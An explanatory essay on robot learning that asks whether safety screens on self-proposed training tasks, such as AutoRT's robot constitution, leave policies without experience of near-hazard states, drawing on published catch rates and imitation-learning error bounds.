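# Does Safety-Filtered Training Data Leave Robots Unprepared for Hazards?

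## How do robots choose their own training tasks, and why might a safety screen leave a gap?

In robot learning, a program learns its behaviour from recorded experience, whereas older industrial robots follow motions that an engineer wrote in advance. The field has a persistent shortage of data. The internet supplies vast amounts of text and pictures, but the most useful records of what a robot arm sensed, how it moved and what happened next come from real robots. Ye, Fu and colleagues note in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, that every hour of this recording needs hardware, an operator and someone to reset the scene.

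One way around the shortage is to let robots gather their own practice data. A language model suggests tasks based on what the robot's camera shows, a safety check rejects the dangerous ones, and the robot attempts the rest. This approach scales well, but a robot that has practised only safe tasks may never have come close to danger, and may handle it badly in a home or an office. Driving models raise a similar worry, since their logs contain very few near-crashes. How serious the problem is for these robots depends on how they learn and what the safety check removes.

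### Policies and how they learn

A policy is the learned program that turns what a robot senses into its next action. It takes in camera images, joint positions and often an instruction in words, and outputs a small movement of the arm and gripper. The policy then runs again on the changed scene, so its actions help determine which situations the robot meets next, including bad ones.

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded actions. The recordings usually come from a teleoperator, a person who steers the robot with a hand controller. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form, the training data pairs each state with the action the person took, and training adjusts the policy until its outputs match those actions. This does not teach the policy why an action was good or what a different action would have led to. In a state unlike any in the recordings, the policy has no action to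 copy, so it extrapolates.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by making rewarded actions more likely, using experience from the real world, simulation or stored data. It often also trains a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a state or an action. Reinforcement learning can discover what to do in states that no demonstrator entered, but only if the training data include those states and the reward distinguishes good behaviour from bad in them.

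Much recent work uses vision-language-action models. These are policies built by taking a vision-language model, which is pretrained on large collections of images and text, and training it to output robot actions. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), a study of these models under safety filters, describes them as mapping instructions and camera images to actions within a single system. Some encode each movement as tokens, the same units the underlying model uses for words. Others, as Ye and colleagues explain, produce continuous motions by starting from random noise and refining it. Because of its pretraining, a model may have learned from text that knives cut even if no robot recording contains a knife, but that knowledge may not affect the robot's actions.

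### AutoRT, step by step

The best-documented robots that set their own tasks worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, January 2024) describes a fleet of mobile robots, each with a single arm, a wheeled base and a camera on its head. Over seven months in four office buildings, 53 robots collected about 77,000 episodes, each a single attempt at one task. More than 20 robots ran at once at the busiest times, and one person usually supervised three to five of them. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in the system, but the report is still useful because it includes the system's rules and prompts in full.

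In a hypothetical example, a robot has to clear a table after a meal. The table has plates, a cup and a crumpled napkin on it. There is a knife under the napkin, and a child is standing close enough to reach it.

AutoRT first drives the robot to a spot sampled from a stored map of the building, which links objects to positions. It favours spots with objects similar to those on a fixed list of familiar things, such as cups, sponges and snack jars. Ahn and colleagues chose the list to steer practice towards easier tasks, so some selection happens before any safety rule applies.

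Once the robot faces the table, a vision-language model describes the scene and names five objects in it, perhaps two plates, a cup, a spoon and the napkin. A large language model then receives this text, but not the image, along with a list of rules and a description of what the robot can do. The tasks it proposes are called self-proposed tasks. The prompt depends on who or what will carry them out. For a teleoperator, it asks for ten complex and dexterous tasks, and for a simple picking routine, it asks for three objects to pick up.

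The language model that proposes tasks does not reliably follow its instructions, so AutoRT uses another prompted language model to check each proposal before the robot attempts it. This check, called the task screen, rejects impossible tasks as well as unsafe ones. The second model receives the same rules and a summary of the ways the robot can act, and it must either assign one of these ways to each proposal or give a reason for refusing it. In the worked examples that Ahn and colleagues supply to it, "pick person" fails because a robot may not harm a person, peeling a banana fails because it takes two hands, and picking up a shadow fails because a shadow is not an object.

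The system picks one accepted task at random. A teleoperator, a script that can only pick things up, or RT-2 (an early vision-language-action model from Google) then attempts it. The script ran roughly 95 per cent of the episodes, and most of those failed. After each episode, the system scores how different it looks from earlier data, then starts again.

### What the rules exclude

Ahn and colleagues call their list of rules a robot constitution. It opens with three laws adapted from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, in order of priority: a robot may not injure a human being, must protect itself, and must obey orders. Asimov put obedience above self-protection, but Ahn and colleagues swapped the two because, at present, robots need more protection from people's requests than people need from robots. Three safety rules then forbid the robot to attempt tasks involving humans, animals or other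 living things, to interact with sharp objects such as knives, or to interact with electrical objects such as computers. The main text of their report also lists fragile objects, but none of the printed rules covers them. Two more rules, which concern the robot's body, exclude objects heavier than a book and tasks that need two arms.

These rules all govern which task the robot starts, and none covers what it should do if a hand appears between it and the plate it is already carrying. Asimov's original first law also forbade a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction, but Ahn and colleagues dropped that clause, citing their robot's limited agency. Dropping it is sensible for a machine that mostly picks up snack bags, but it removes the only wording in the list that would have applied to a danger the robot did not start.

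In the dinner table example, the screen catches only some of the hazards. It should reject "pick up the knife" when the knife is in plain view. If the knife is under a napkin, the scene description doesn't mention it, so "pick up the napkin" breaks no rule and the screen accepts it. The screen rejects tasks that involve the child, but it might accept one that involves a plate half a metre from her elbow.

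AutoRT relied on physical precautions as well as language models. During regular operation, staff removed objects that a robot could not safely handle, so the knife would probably have been gone before the robot arrived. The robots paused when the force on their joints passed a threshold, and each had an emergency stop button. At least one supervisor kept every robot in sight unless a barrier closed off the workspace. Teleoperators reviewed each task before performing it. These precautions mattered because the language-model screen let through nearly half of the unsuitable tasks in one hand-labelled sample. They also affect the data, and in the knife's case, clearing the room beforehand may well affect it more than the screen does.

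### Why designers screen anyway

The AutoRT robots practiced in buildings that were in ordinary use, where they shared rooms with staff and outnumbered their supervisors. Ahn and colleagues say that prompting a language model does not guarantee safety, and in judging the screen they count a wrongly accepted task as worse than a wrongly rejected one. That preference seems reasonable around people, but it also means that the screen rejects doubtful tasks, so the robots get no experience from them.

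Deliberately exposing a real robot to danger is not a serious way to train it, since nobody would have a child reach in to teach a robot to cope with a child's hand. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, also from Google DeepMind, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) make the general point that red teaming, the practice of probing a system by trying to make it misbehave, works well enough for chatbots but is hard to do safely with a machine that can hit things. So even if the screen does deprive robots of experience they need, that is a reason to look for the experience elsewhere rather than abolish the screen.

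### Task selection since AutoRT

Later work has moved in two directions, the first of which is to improve the rules. Sermanet and colleagues consider a handwritten constitution too limited to cover the many rare dangerous situations, so they generate rules from data. They take ordinary photographs of homes and offices, ask a vision-language model for an edit that would make each scene precarious, and have an image generator draw it. The first model then writes good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules against the bad ones. In one scene, the edit adds a chainsaw to a tabletop. Grasping it may be right for a robot demolishing a wooden structure and wrong for a robot butler clearing a dining table, so a screen needs to know the context. Their best generated constitution agreed with human judgements on 84.3 per cent of their test questions. Those questions tested how well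 it judges instructions, so the result does not show what a robot learns from the tasks that pass the screen.

The other approach is to narrow the choice of tasks. In *Tether* (2026), a vision-language model plans what the robot should do next from a set of tasks that the designers arranged so that each one ends where another can begin. For example, a pineapple on the table can go to the shelf or into the bowl. In *GUILD* (2026), a vision-language model proposes training tasks that resemble a given target task, using lists of the objects and places in each training scene and a ranking of how much earlier proposals helped. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, give the most explicit selection rule. Their robot arm has a library of eight tasks with cubes, a bowl, a drawer and a mug. A vision-language model determines which tasks are possible in the current scene,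 and the system favours those the policy has recently done badly at. If p is a task's success rate over its last 20 attempts, its weight is the larger of 1 − p and a small constant, and the chance of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of all currently possible tasks. Practising this way, combined with reinforcement learning, raised the average success rate from 55 to 71.9 per cent.

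Fang and colleagues describe no safety screen, and with eight harmless tasks they have little need for one. But a fixed task library excludes tasks just as a screen would, only at an earlier stage. The selection rule favours tasks the robot does badly, but it can choose only from the library. The robot never attempts "lift the napkin off the knife", for example, because that task isn't in the library, however badly the policy would perform on it.

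Some systems let a model invent tasks freely. Fang and colleagues cite Agentic Skill Discovery, a 2025 system in which a language model proposes tasks and writes the rewards, and a vision-language model verifies the results. They also list open-ended discovery of new practice tasks among the next steps for their own robot. If robots invent their own tasks in rooms that people use, they will need a screen like AutoRT's.

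### Near-hazard states

The argument depends on near-hazard states, in which harm will soon follow unless the robot acts correctly, and the robot can still prevent it. At the dinner table, the gripper has closed on the napkin with the knife inside it, the blade sticks out, and the arm is about to swing past the child. Stopping the arm would prevent the injury. The knife was already a hazard a second earlier, when the arm was still above the plates, but the state was not yet near-hazard. A second later, the blade may have cut someone, and the robot can then only limit the damage.

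The boundaries depend on the robot. A slow, light arm can stop in time from positions where a fast, heavy one can't. The correct action also varies. For example, if a hand enters the workspace while the robot is holding a full pot over the table, it is reasonable for the robot to freeze but not to let go.

A failure, by contrast, is an episode in which the robot did not achieve the task, whether or not anything dangerous happened. If the napkin slips from the gripper and lands on the plate, the robot has failed, but nobody was at risk. In Fang and colleagues' recorded run of 456 episodes over six hours, a person had to step in 30 times, all for nuisances rather than dangers: 21 times because an object had dropped into an awkward position, 7 because objects were hard to separate, and 2 because something had left the robot's reach.

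In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of safety in robot manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) distinguish safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure, and criticise most benchmarks for recording only whether the task succeeded. If a robot clears the table but the hidden blade passes a few centimetres from the child's face, the result is an unsafe success. Noticing the hand, stopping and leaving the plates where they are would be a safe failure, which such a benchmark would score lower.

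The training signal can have the same blind spot. In Fang and colleagues' system, a vision-language model compares one image taken before the attempt with one taken after it, then gives a reward of 1 if the task was completed and 0 otherwise. Anything that happens between the two images, including a near miss, leaves the reward unchanged.

The task screen should be distinguished from the success filter, another common device. The screen rejects dangerous tasks before the robot practices them, whereas the success filter drops failed episodes from the data after practice, before a policy is trained. A success filter would keep an episode in which the robot finished its task despite a near miss with the blade, and discard one in which it carefully stopped before finishing.

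### Who says that robot data lacks danger?

A general version of this complaint is now common in the field's surveys. Ye and colleagues write that most robot datasets are strongly biased towards successful expert demonstrations, and that their makers frequently discard failed, near-failed and clumsy episodes or label them only coarsely. They argue that a policy trained on the remaining data may learn to complete a task when all goes well, but gets little training in recognising a developing failure, identifying its cause or recovering. They want future datasets to record what preceded a failure, when it began and how the robot recovered.

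Kim and colleagues argue that a policy trained mainly on successful demonstrations can fail to learn to stop, ask for clarification, recover or avoid hidden physical risks. They compare this with language models, which do not become safe through scale alone and need data curated for safe behaviour. They say robot datasets should include hazards, near misses, unsafe successes and failed attempts. Sermanet and colleagues had earlier attributed the fragility of robot-controlling models largely to a lack of data that densely covers the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour.

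These are well-informed judgements about how people collect data, but they are weaker evidence of what the resulting robots do. The two surveys also focus mainly on success bias, which comes from demonstration and the success filter. A project could fix that bias by keeping failed attempts in its data while still screening every task. The habit of discarding failures may be weakening anyway. Ye and colleagues mention π0.7, a recent vision-language-action model whose results suggest that lower-quality recordings can be useful if the prompts are clear enough, though they call the observation preliminary.

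### The argument in four premises

Applied to robots that choose and screen their own tasks, the complaint becomes a more specific argument.

1. Screening removes near-hazard states from the training data.
2. A policy acts badly in states that are absent from its data.
3. Near-hazard states occur at deployment.
4. Nothing else in the system covers the gap.

If all four premises hold, the deployed robot will handle near-hazard states badly, partly because of the screen. The argument fails if any premise is false.

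A safety screen filters out hazardous tasks, but a robot can still encounter hazardous states while practising the tasks that pass. The napkin task, for example, passes the screen and leads the robot straight to a knife. Screening therefore doesn't necessarily leave a robot without experience of hazards. Even where that experience is missing, the screen may not be the cause, because a robot practising without one might rarely have encountered a child's hand either.

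Whether a policy will act badly in states absent from its training data depends on how absent those states are and on what "badly" means. Coverage, meaning how well the training data represents the states the policy will meet, is a matter of degree. A policy that has never encountered a knife in a napkin may have encountered many other lumpy objects. The rescues in Fang and colleagues' system are weak evidence that absent states cause trouble. They mostly occurred when a failure had left objects in arrangements that the training data covered poorly, from which the underlying policy had little ability to recover. But those cases involved mugs in odd positions, and applying the finding to dangerous situations would require separate evidence.

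The easiest of the four claims to accept is that near-hazard states occur at deployment. A deployed robot can run the same task screen and refuse requests to handle knives, but this does not stop it from encountering a knife that nobody mentioned or a child who walks in halfway through the job. AutoRT's staff cleared unsafe objects away in advance and kept the robots in view. A family with a household robot will not do either regularly. It is still unclear how often near-hazard states arise, which matters a good deal for how much effort the gap deserves.

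Designers are more likely to dispute the last premise than the others, since they rarely rely on the policy alone for safety. A runtime safety filter, a program that checks each action as the robot acts and overrides unsafe ones, could stop the arm before the blade reached the child, whatever the policy had practised. The underlying vision-language model might also recognise the knife from its pretraining. But the parts of such a system affect one another. *Intervention-Robust VLA* points out that a safety filter may push a robot into states outside the policy's training data, where the policy becomes worse at its task. After the filter stops the arm short of the child, the policy must continue from a position that its training never included.

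## Does screening tasks keep near-hazard states out of the data?

The first premise is that screening removes near-hazard states from the training data. AutoRT is the best place to check this, because Ahn and colleagues published counts of what their screen rejected and how the robots' attempts turned out. They counted tasks and episodes rather than near-hazard states, so their figures are only indirect evidence.

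### What the screen caught

Ahn and colleagues tested the task screen in ordinary surroundings by labelling all 259 tasks that the language model had proposed in 64 scenes. They judged 228 of these acceptable (88 per cent). The screen let 214 tasks through, of which 200 were acceptable (93 per cent). It therefore rejected 17 of the 31 unsuitable tasks and 28 of the 228 acceptable ones.

So the screen rejected more good tasks than bad ones. That fits the designers' preference for rejecting tasks when in doubt, but it removed about an eighth of the acceptable tasks from the data. Some of these may have been harmless tasks that sounded risky. Sermanet and colleagues describe a similar case in their own rule-checking model, which flagged cutting a banana because it classed the banana as fragile.

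In their "% Safe" column, Ahn and colleagues count a task as safe only if the robot can also do it. The 31 unsuitable tasks may therefore include two-handed jobs and attempts to pick up shadows, and the published figures do not separate these from dangerous tasks. If only five of the 31 were dangerous, the screen could have caught all five or none. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models and learning methods for robots, describes the result as 17 of 31 "unsafe" proposals, but the label does not justify calling all 31 unsafe.

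The sample is also small. If the tasks were independent, catching 17 of 31 unsuitable ones would be compatible with a true catch rate of about 38 to 71 per cent. They weren't, since about four came from each scene, so the real uncertainty is wider. The figures are enough to show that the language model alone let many unsuitable tasks through, but not to give a catch rate for knives.

AutoRT, however, also relied on people to reject unsuitable tasks. The 14 that got past the language model were all proposals for teleoperators, which Ahn and colleagues attribute to a prompt that requires varied tasks, and the teleoperators rejected every one. Together, the language model and the teleoperators removed all 31 unsuitable tasks. The combined process could still miss some in further use, because one that misses 9 per cent of unsuitable tasks would catch all 31 about one time in twenty.

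Ahn and colleagues also set up five scenes containing things the robot should not touch, including lifelike toy animals, sharp items and people. They tried three prompts for proposing tasks, then applied the screen and its rules to the proposed tasks.

| Prompt for proposing tasks | Safe and feasible before the screen | Safe and feasible after the screen | Unsuitable tasks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
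| Asks for unsafe tasks | 13 of 49 | 13 of 15 | 34 of 36 |
| Contains no rules | 9 of 50 | 8 of 14 | 35 of 41 |
| Contains the rules | 35 of 50 | 25 of 30 | 10 of 15 |

(For the last cell Ahn and colleagues print 26 of 39, but their other counts imply 10 of 15. Both come to 67 per cent.)

The bottom row shows how AutoRT normally runs, with the rules at both steps. Even then, 5 of the 30 tasks that passed the screen were unsuitable. Much of the narrowing happened before screening, when putting the rules in the proposal prompt raised the suitable share from 18 to 70 per cent. A project that removed its screen but kept its prompt would therefore still collect fairly tame data.

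The catch rate falls from 94 per cent in the top row to 67 per cent in the bottom one. I suspect this is because the cases in the bottom row are subtler. The examples point that way, but this is a guess.

The top row's prompt gives the model examples that are easy to reject, such as walking into a person or poking someone with a pen. The rules in the bottom row's prompt had already removed most such proposals, so the tasks that reached the screen were harder to classify. In a scene with scissors and a fire extinguisher, the screen rejected every task involving the scissors. It also rejected lifting the extinguisher because of its weight, but accepted rotating it to check its label. The bottom row has just 15 unsuitable tasks, so the trend is only suggestive.

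Newer models would probably be better at the easy part of screening, which is spotting hazards named in a written description. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested leading models from September 2025 on scenarios drawn from hospital injury reports. Three large models averaged 92.3 per cent at naming the likely injury from a written description. The best score was 74 per cent at judging whether an action would raise or lower the risk, which is closer to what a task screen does. When the models had to point at objects in a picture while respecting a robot's physical limits, they broke those limits in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. These figures are probably also dated, since Google DeepMind (2026) claims significant gains on such benchmarks in its model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2. Better screens make the first premise more plausible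 for hazards that a task description names, because fewer of those tasks will pass the screen.

### Plenty of failures, few of them dangerous

Even with task screening, about 59,000 of AutoRT's 77,000 episodes were failures. The scripted picking routine succeeded in 21 per cent of its 73,293 episodes, RT-2 in 4.7 per cent of its 936 (about 44 episodes), and teleoperators in 82 per cent of their 3,060.

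Other robots that practise on self-proposed tasks also produce many failures. In *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model generated instructions for a robot arm playing with bowls, blocks, soft toys and a towel. Over 30 hours the arm produced missed grasps, slips and collisions, and in a comparison on one set of objects its data covered a visibly wider range of events than data from human operators. Screened self-practice therefore does not yield only clean demonstrations in these systems.

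But a policy learns nothing about a knife near a hand from failing to grasp a sponge. The two states look different, and the robot should try again after missing the sponge but stop when the knife is near a hand. A collision between a gripper and a wooden block is somewhat more relevant because it shows unintended contact, but it involves no person and so can't show how much room a person needs.

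### How a harmless task becomes dangerous

A knife under a napkin gets past the screen because the scene description omits it. Perhaps more often, the description is complete but the scene changes after the screen has accepted the task. AutoRT's robots worked in buildings where people could walk up to them mid-episode. The list of familiar things used to steer the robots towards new spots included "human", but as one entry among dozens it can't have had much effect.

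Ahn and colleagues gave their screen worked examples, and two of the tasks accepted in them are ordinary chores that could still injure someone. Closing a drawer is harmless unless somebody's fingers are in it. The instruction to pour a kettle into a plant pot doesn't specify whether the water is hot or whether anyone is standing beside the plant. Accepting both tasks is reasonable, because a screen that rejected every task that could conceivably lead to injury would leave the robot with nothing to practise.

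The robot may also do something other than what its instruction describes. Yin and colleagues found that small changes to an instruction, such as a different verb, often changed their policy's behaviour greatly, and they deliberately used this to get more varied data. In *Tether*, a bowl that the arm was moving between a table and a shelf occasionally fell and landed upside down, which caused most of the five human interventions in about 26 hours. The falls hurt nobody in the lab, but the same slip with a pan of soup on a kitchen shelf would be a near-hazard state, even though the instruction would be just as harmless.

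Even when a near-hazard state enters the data this way, the recording may not show an action worth copying. AutoRT's picking script, which ran most episodes, locates the object once, moves to the stored position, closes the gripper and lifts by 25 centimetres. Its pseudocode contains no check for people. If the child reached for the cup while the script was running, the arm would keep moving until a supervisor or the force limit stopped it, and the recording would pair a near-hazard state with the wrong action.

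### Three ways to lose the data

The task screen removes whole categories of hazard from the data. Once it rejects every task that involves sharp objects, the dataset has no recordings of blades, and changing the training method later cannot add them. Clearing dangerous objects from the room before recording has the same effect, and it also removes hazards that a scene description would miss.

Physical guardrails and human stops act during an episode. AutoRT's force limit acts only once the arm is pressing on something, whereas a supervisor with a stop button could act earlier. In either case, the recording may include the approach to danger, but it ends before the robot has shown how to get out of it. Yin and colleagues instead limited how far each joint could move and kept the arm inside a conservative workspace. Those limits let it run unattended for up to eight hours, including overnight,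 when few people would have been around to appear in the recordings.

Ahn and colleagues don't report how many pauses or stops occurred, so the number of episodes cut short this way is unknown. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of concepts and techniques, recommends recording the safety-filtered commands, the reason for ending and any human involvement for each autonomous episode. With these records, an engineer could find every episode that ended with a stop and examine the seconds before it.

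Engineers apply the success filter last, when they choose what to train on. *Tether* trained its later policies only on the 1,085 of 1,946 attempts that succeeded, which excluded the other 861. Twice during those runs, the robot accidentally righted an upside-down bowl by squeezing it against the shelf. A success filter keeps this small piece of recovery data only if the robot also completed its assigned task. Ahn and colleagues likewise describe their training test as behaviour cloning on filtered data. Keeping only AutoRT's successes would leave about 18,000 episodes.

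This loss is the easiest to reverse, because researchers can keep the failed episodes for other uses. Yin and colleagues trained a world model on theirs, since a model trained only on successes tends to predict success where the real robot would fail. But the filter is a poor way to select near-hazard states, because it keeps near misses and drops careful stops.

### An invented calculation

No one has published how often AutoRT's robots met near-hazard states, so the following numbers are invented, apart from the dataset's 77,000 episodes. Suppose one episode in 1,000 would contain a near-hazard state if nobody screened the tasks. The dataset would then hold 77 such episodes. If screening removed 95 per cent of them, about 4 would remain. If a success filter then kept near-hazard episodes at AutoRT's overall success rate, about 23 per cent, roughly 1 would remain.

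The result depends heavily on the inputs. If half of the 77 near-hazard states arose during harmless-looking tasks, even a perfect task screen would leave about 38. If the underlying rate were one in 10,000, the unscreened robots would have met only about 8, and most of the shortage would come from the rarity of danger in offices rather than screening.

The total also doesn't show how many episodes of each kind are lost. We can illustrate this by dividing the 77 episodes into three invented categories and comparing two screens that each remove 95 per cent overall.

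| Near-hazard episodes involving | No screening | Losses spread evenly | Losses by category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blades | 30 | 1.5 | 0 |
| People reaching in | 25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Falling or spilling objects | 22 | 1.1 | 3.85 |
| Total | 77 | 3.85 | 3.85 |

Both screens leave about 4 episodes on average. If the losses are spread evenly across categories, the policy has only a fair chance of some experience with each kind of danger. Assuming episodes arrive independently, the probability of recording none from a category with an expected count of m is e^−m. That probability is 22 per cent for blades, and the chance that at least one of the three categories is empty is 63 per cent. If the losses instead fall by category, the data contain about four episodes with falling objects and none with a blade or a reaching hand.

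A larger fleet can make up for thin coverage by collecting more episodes, but it can't fill a category that the rules exclude. With ten times as many episodes, the evenly thinned dataset would have about 15 with blades and 12 or 13 with people reaching in, and an empty category would be very unlikely. The other dataset would have about 38 episodes of falling objects but still none with a blade.

For blades, AutoRT was probably close to the right-hand column, because the rules excluded sharp objects and staff cleared away unsafe objects. People are harder to place because the rules forbade tasks that involved them, but they shared the rooms with the robots and could reach towards a table at any time. Someone would have to search the recordings for hands near the gripper to find out how often people reached in and what the robot did next.

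## Why would a policy act badly in states missing from its data?

A policy trained on data with no blades or reaching hands still outputs some action when a hand appears, and that action could be safe. The reasons to expect an unsafe one depend on how the policy learned. An imitation policy can drift away from anything its demonstrator did, a critic can overrate actions whose bad results are missing from its data, and a system that keeps learning can forget what it learned from early accidents.

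### How imitation errors compound

A policy that copies demonstrations makes small errors, and each error changes what the robot senses next. Suppose the dinner-table robot reaches two centimetres too far and grips a cup by its rim. The teleoperator's recordings contain no cup held that way, so the robot's next action is more likely to be wrong too, a problem researchers call compounding error.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound on how much worse a policy can do than the expert it imitates. An episode lasts T steps, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. If the policy's average chance of choosing a different action from the expert's is ε in the states the expert visits, its total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

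An informal argument gives the same formula. Until its first mistake, the policy is in the same states as the expert would have been, so its chance of making any mistake during the episode is at most Tε. After a mistake, it may reach states that are missing from the demonstrations, and in the worst case each of the remaining steps, of which there are at most T, has a cost of 1. The extra cost is therefore at most Tε times T, or T²ε.

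If T = 200, which is 40 seconds of work at five decisions a second, and ε = 0.001, the policy agrees with the expert 99.9 per cent of the time, yet the bound on the extra cost is 200² × 0.001 = 40, out of a possible 200. Even if every step from the first mistake onwards costs 1, the expected extra cost is only about 19, because the first mistake usually comes partway through. But in some problems the cost does grow with T², so a bound based on ε alone can't be much better.

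More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game, on a track that floats in space, by copying a human player. Extra laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that played almost perfectly and always jumped well before each obstacle. The learned program often got stuck against an obstacle because nothing in its data showed how to get free.

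The effect is smaller when a policy's outputs have little influence on its later inputs. Ross and colleagues also tested a program that reads handwritten words one letter at a time, using each guess to help with the next. Plain imitation got 83.6 per cent of characters right, and training on the program's own mistakes raised that only to 85.5. A wrong letter changes a small part of the next input, whereas a wrong arm movement can move everything on the table.

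### Letting an expert label the policy's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Designers first train a policy on ordinary demonstrations, then let it act and record the states it reaches. An expert labels each state with the action the expert would have taken, and the designers add these labeled examples to all the earlier data and train again. In early rounds, the expert can also take control some of the time so that the data don't fill up with mistakes that a slightly better policy would never make. After several rounds, the designers keep the policy that does best in validation.

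On the kart track, each round consisted of one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. After 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off.

The bound changes too. Let ε now be the policy's error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Imagine an episode that the expert runs from start to finish, then hand it over to the policy one step at a time. Each handover adds cost only if the policy disagrees with the expert at that step. On average that has a chance of ε, and it adds at most u. Over T steps, the extra cost is at most uTε. (DAgger's full guarantee adds a constant that does not grow with T, and the number of rounds it needs grows roughly with uT.)

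With the same numbers, this comes to 0.2u. If a wrong action takes about three steps to correct, the upper bound is 0.6, compared with 40 for plain imitation. The comparison somewhat favors DAgger because the two error rates are measured in different states. A clumsy policy reaches a wider variety of states than an expert does, so an error rate of 0.001 may be harder to achieve across them.

### What one mistake costs near a hazard

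The constant u is small when the expert can easily recover from a mistake. If the gripper misses the cup, the expert reopens it and tries again. In a near-hazard state, such as the blade swinging towards the child, even the expert may be unable to recover from one wrong action. The value of u can then be as large as the cost of the whole remaining episode, up to 200. At that value, DAgger's guarantee is 0.2 × 200, which is 40 again and no better than the guarantee for plain imitation.

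The cost scale also understates the harm. Because the cost is capped at 1 per step, a serious injury can't count for more than 200 steps of fumbling.

Since u is a maximum, a single dangerous state can determine its value for the whole task, however rare that state is. A more informative calculation takes each kind of state separately and multiplies how often the policy meets it, how often the policy errs there and how much harm an error does. The numbers below are invented and assume that one episode in 100 contains a single near-hazard step.

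| | Ordinary steps | Near-hazard steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average number per episode | 200 | 0.01 |
| Error rate | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Cost of one error | 3 | 200 |
| Extra cost per episode | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The near-hazard steps add more cost than all the ordinary ones together, whereas they would add just 0.002 if the policy were as reliable near hazards as elsewhere. Yet they raise the overall error rate only from 0.001 to about 0.001025, so a test that reports average accuracy would miss the difference. In this example, then, a high error rate near hazards matters even though hazards are rare, and the worry is that a policy will have one if its data contain no hazards.

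DAgger could in principle lower that error rate, but only if a half-trained policy first reaches the near-hazard states. Falling off the track is harmless in a kart game, whereas a real robot's mistake near a hazard could do damage. AutoRT's robots did record states that their own control programs had led them into, as DAgger requires. However, DAgger also requires an expert to label those states with the right action, and AutoRT's routine did not include that step.

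### When plain copying is enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that behaviour cloning often need not do badly on long tasks, contrary to a belief encouraged by the T² bound. The analysis counts whole episodes rather than steps, and considers the chance that the policy departs from the expert at any point in an episode.

They study behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more heavily the less probability it gives to the expert's recorded action. Let n be the number of demonstrations, R the largest total reward an episode can earn and |Π| the number of candidate policies. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most 8R × log(2|Π|/δ)/n, with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound does not explicitly include T, the number of steps in an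 episode. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T, which is still much slower than growth in proportion to T².

Foster and colleagues' analysis does not contradict Ross and colleagues' bound, which holds the error rate per step, ε, fixed. If ε stays at 0.001 while the episode grows from 200 to 400 steps, the upper limit on the chance of any mistake rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and the bound on the extra cost rises from 40 to 160. In Foster and colleagues' version, the chance of ever departing from the expert depends on the number of demonstrations and the complexity of the policy class, but not directly on episode length. If that chance stays at 0.2, the bound for 400 steps is 80.

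In tests of the prediction on a simulated two-legged walker and an Atari game, with episodes of 50 to 500 steps, longer episodes did not noticeably widen the gap between policy and expert. They widened it slightly in a simple driving task with obstacles, and more in a bracket-matching task, because longer sequences there required a more complex policy.

The result requires that the policy use the same parameters at every step, as almost all current ones do, and that the set of candidate policies include the expert's own. Foster and colleagues met the second condition in their experiments by giving the imitator the same network design as the expert. A robot copying a teleoperator may not meet it, since a person standing in the room can react to a child who doesn't appear on the robot's camera. If even the best candidate policy errs at some fixed rate per step, the extra factor of T can return.

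A robot can enter an unfamiliar state through its own mistake or because the world changes around it. Foster and colleagues address the robot's own mistakes, and their guarantee assumes that the policy works in the same conditions as the demonstrator did. If no child came near the table during the demonstrations and one does after deployment, the guarantee no longer applies, however many demonstrations the robot has. Even if one demonstration in 1,000 included a child, a policy that failed every time a child appeared would lose only a thousandth of R on average.

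Foster and colleagues also construct a problem in which a policy could learn which of two experts to copy by visiting a state that the expert never visits. A learner that deliberately goes there needs only a few episodes, whereas DAgger and learners with only recorded data gain nothing from that state. They call the example somewhat contrived, but it shows that experience outside the demonstrations can help far more than extra demonstrations.

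### Continuous movements

The bounds so far treat each action as either right or wrong. That suits a program that presses buttons, but not a robot arm, which might move 10.1 millimetres when it should move 10. An arm with that small an error at every step would always count as wrong, so ε would be 1 and the T² bound would be useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) therefore measures how far the action is from the expert's.

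On that measure, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even in a stable system, where the effects of any disturbance die away if left alone. Simchowitz and colleagues construct such problems for policies that are smooth (their output changes gradually as the input changes) and have no more than simple random noise. The error grows by 5 per cent a step until it reaches a ceiling, which over 200 steps would be a factor of about 17,000. In unstable systems with enough dimensions, the error can double at every step, and no policy or learning method avoids this if it learns only from demonstrations. That includes offline reinforcement learning, which trains on stored data without acting.

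A simplified version of their construction shows why the error grows. Let x be the arm's distance from the expert's path. At each step the physics multiplies x by either 1.1 or −1.1, using the same number every time, and the policy then adds a correction. The right correction is −1.1x in the first case and 1.1x in the second. The expert never leaves the path, so x and the correction are always 0, and the recordings are identical in both cases. If the policy corrects for the wrong sign, an error of 1 millimetre grows to 2.2 millimetres after one step and more than 50 after five. With no correction, the error after five steps would be only 1.6 millimetres.

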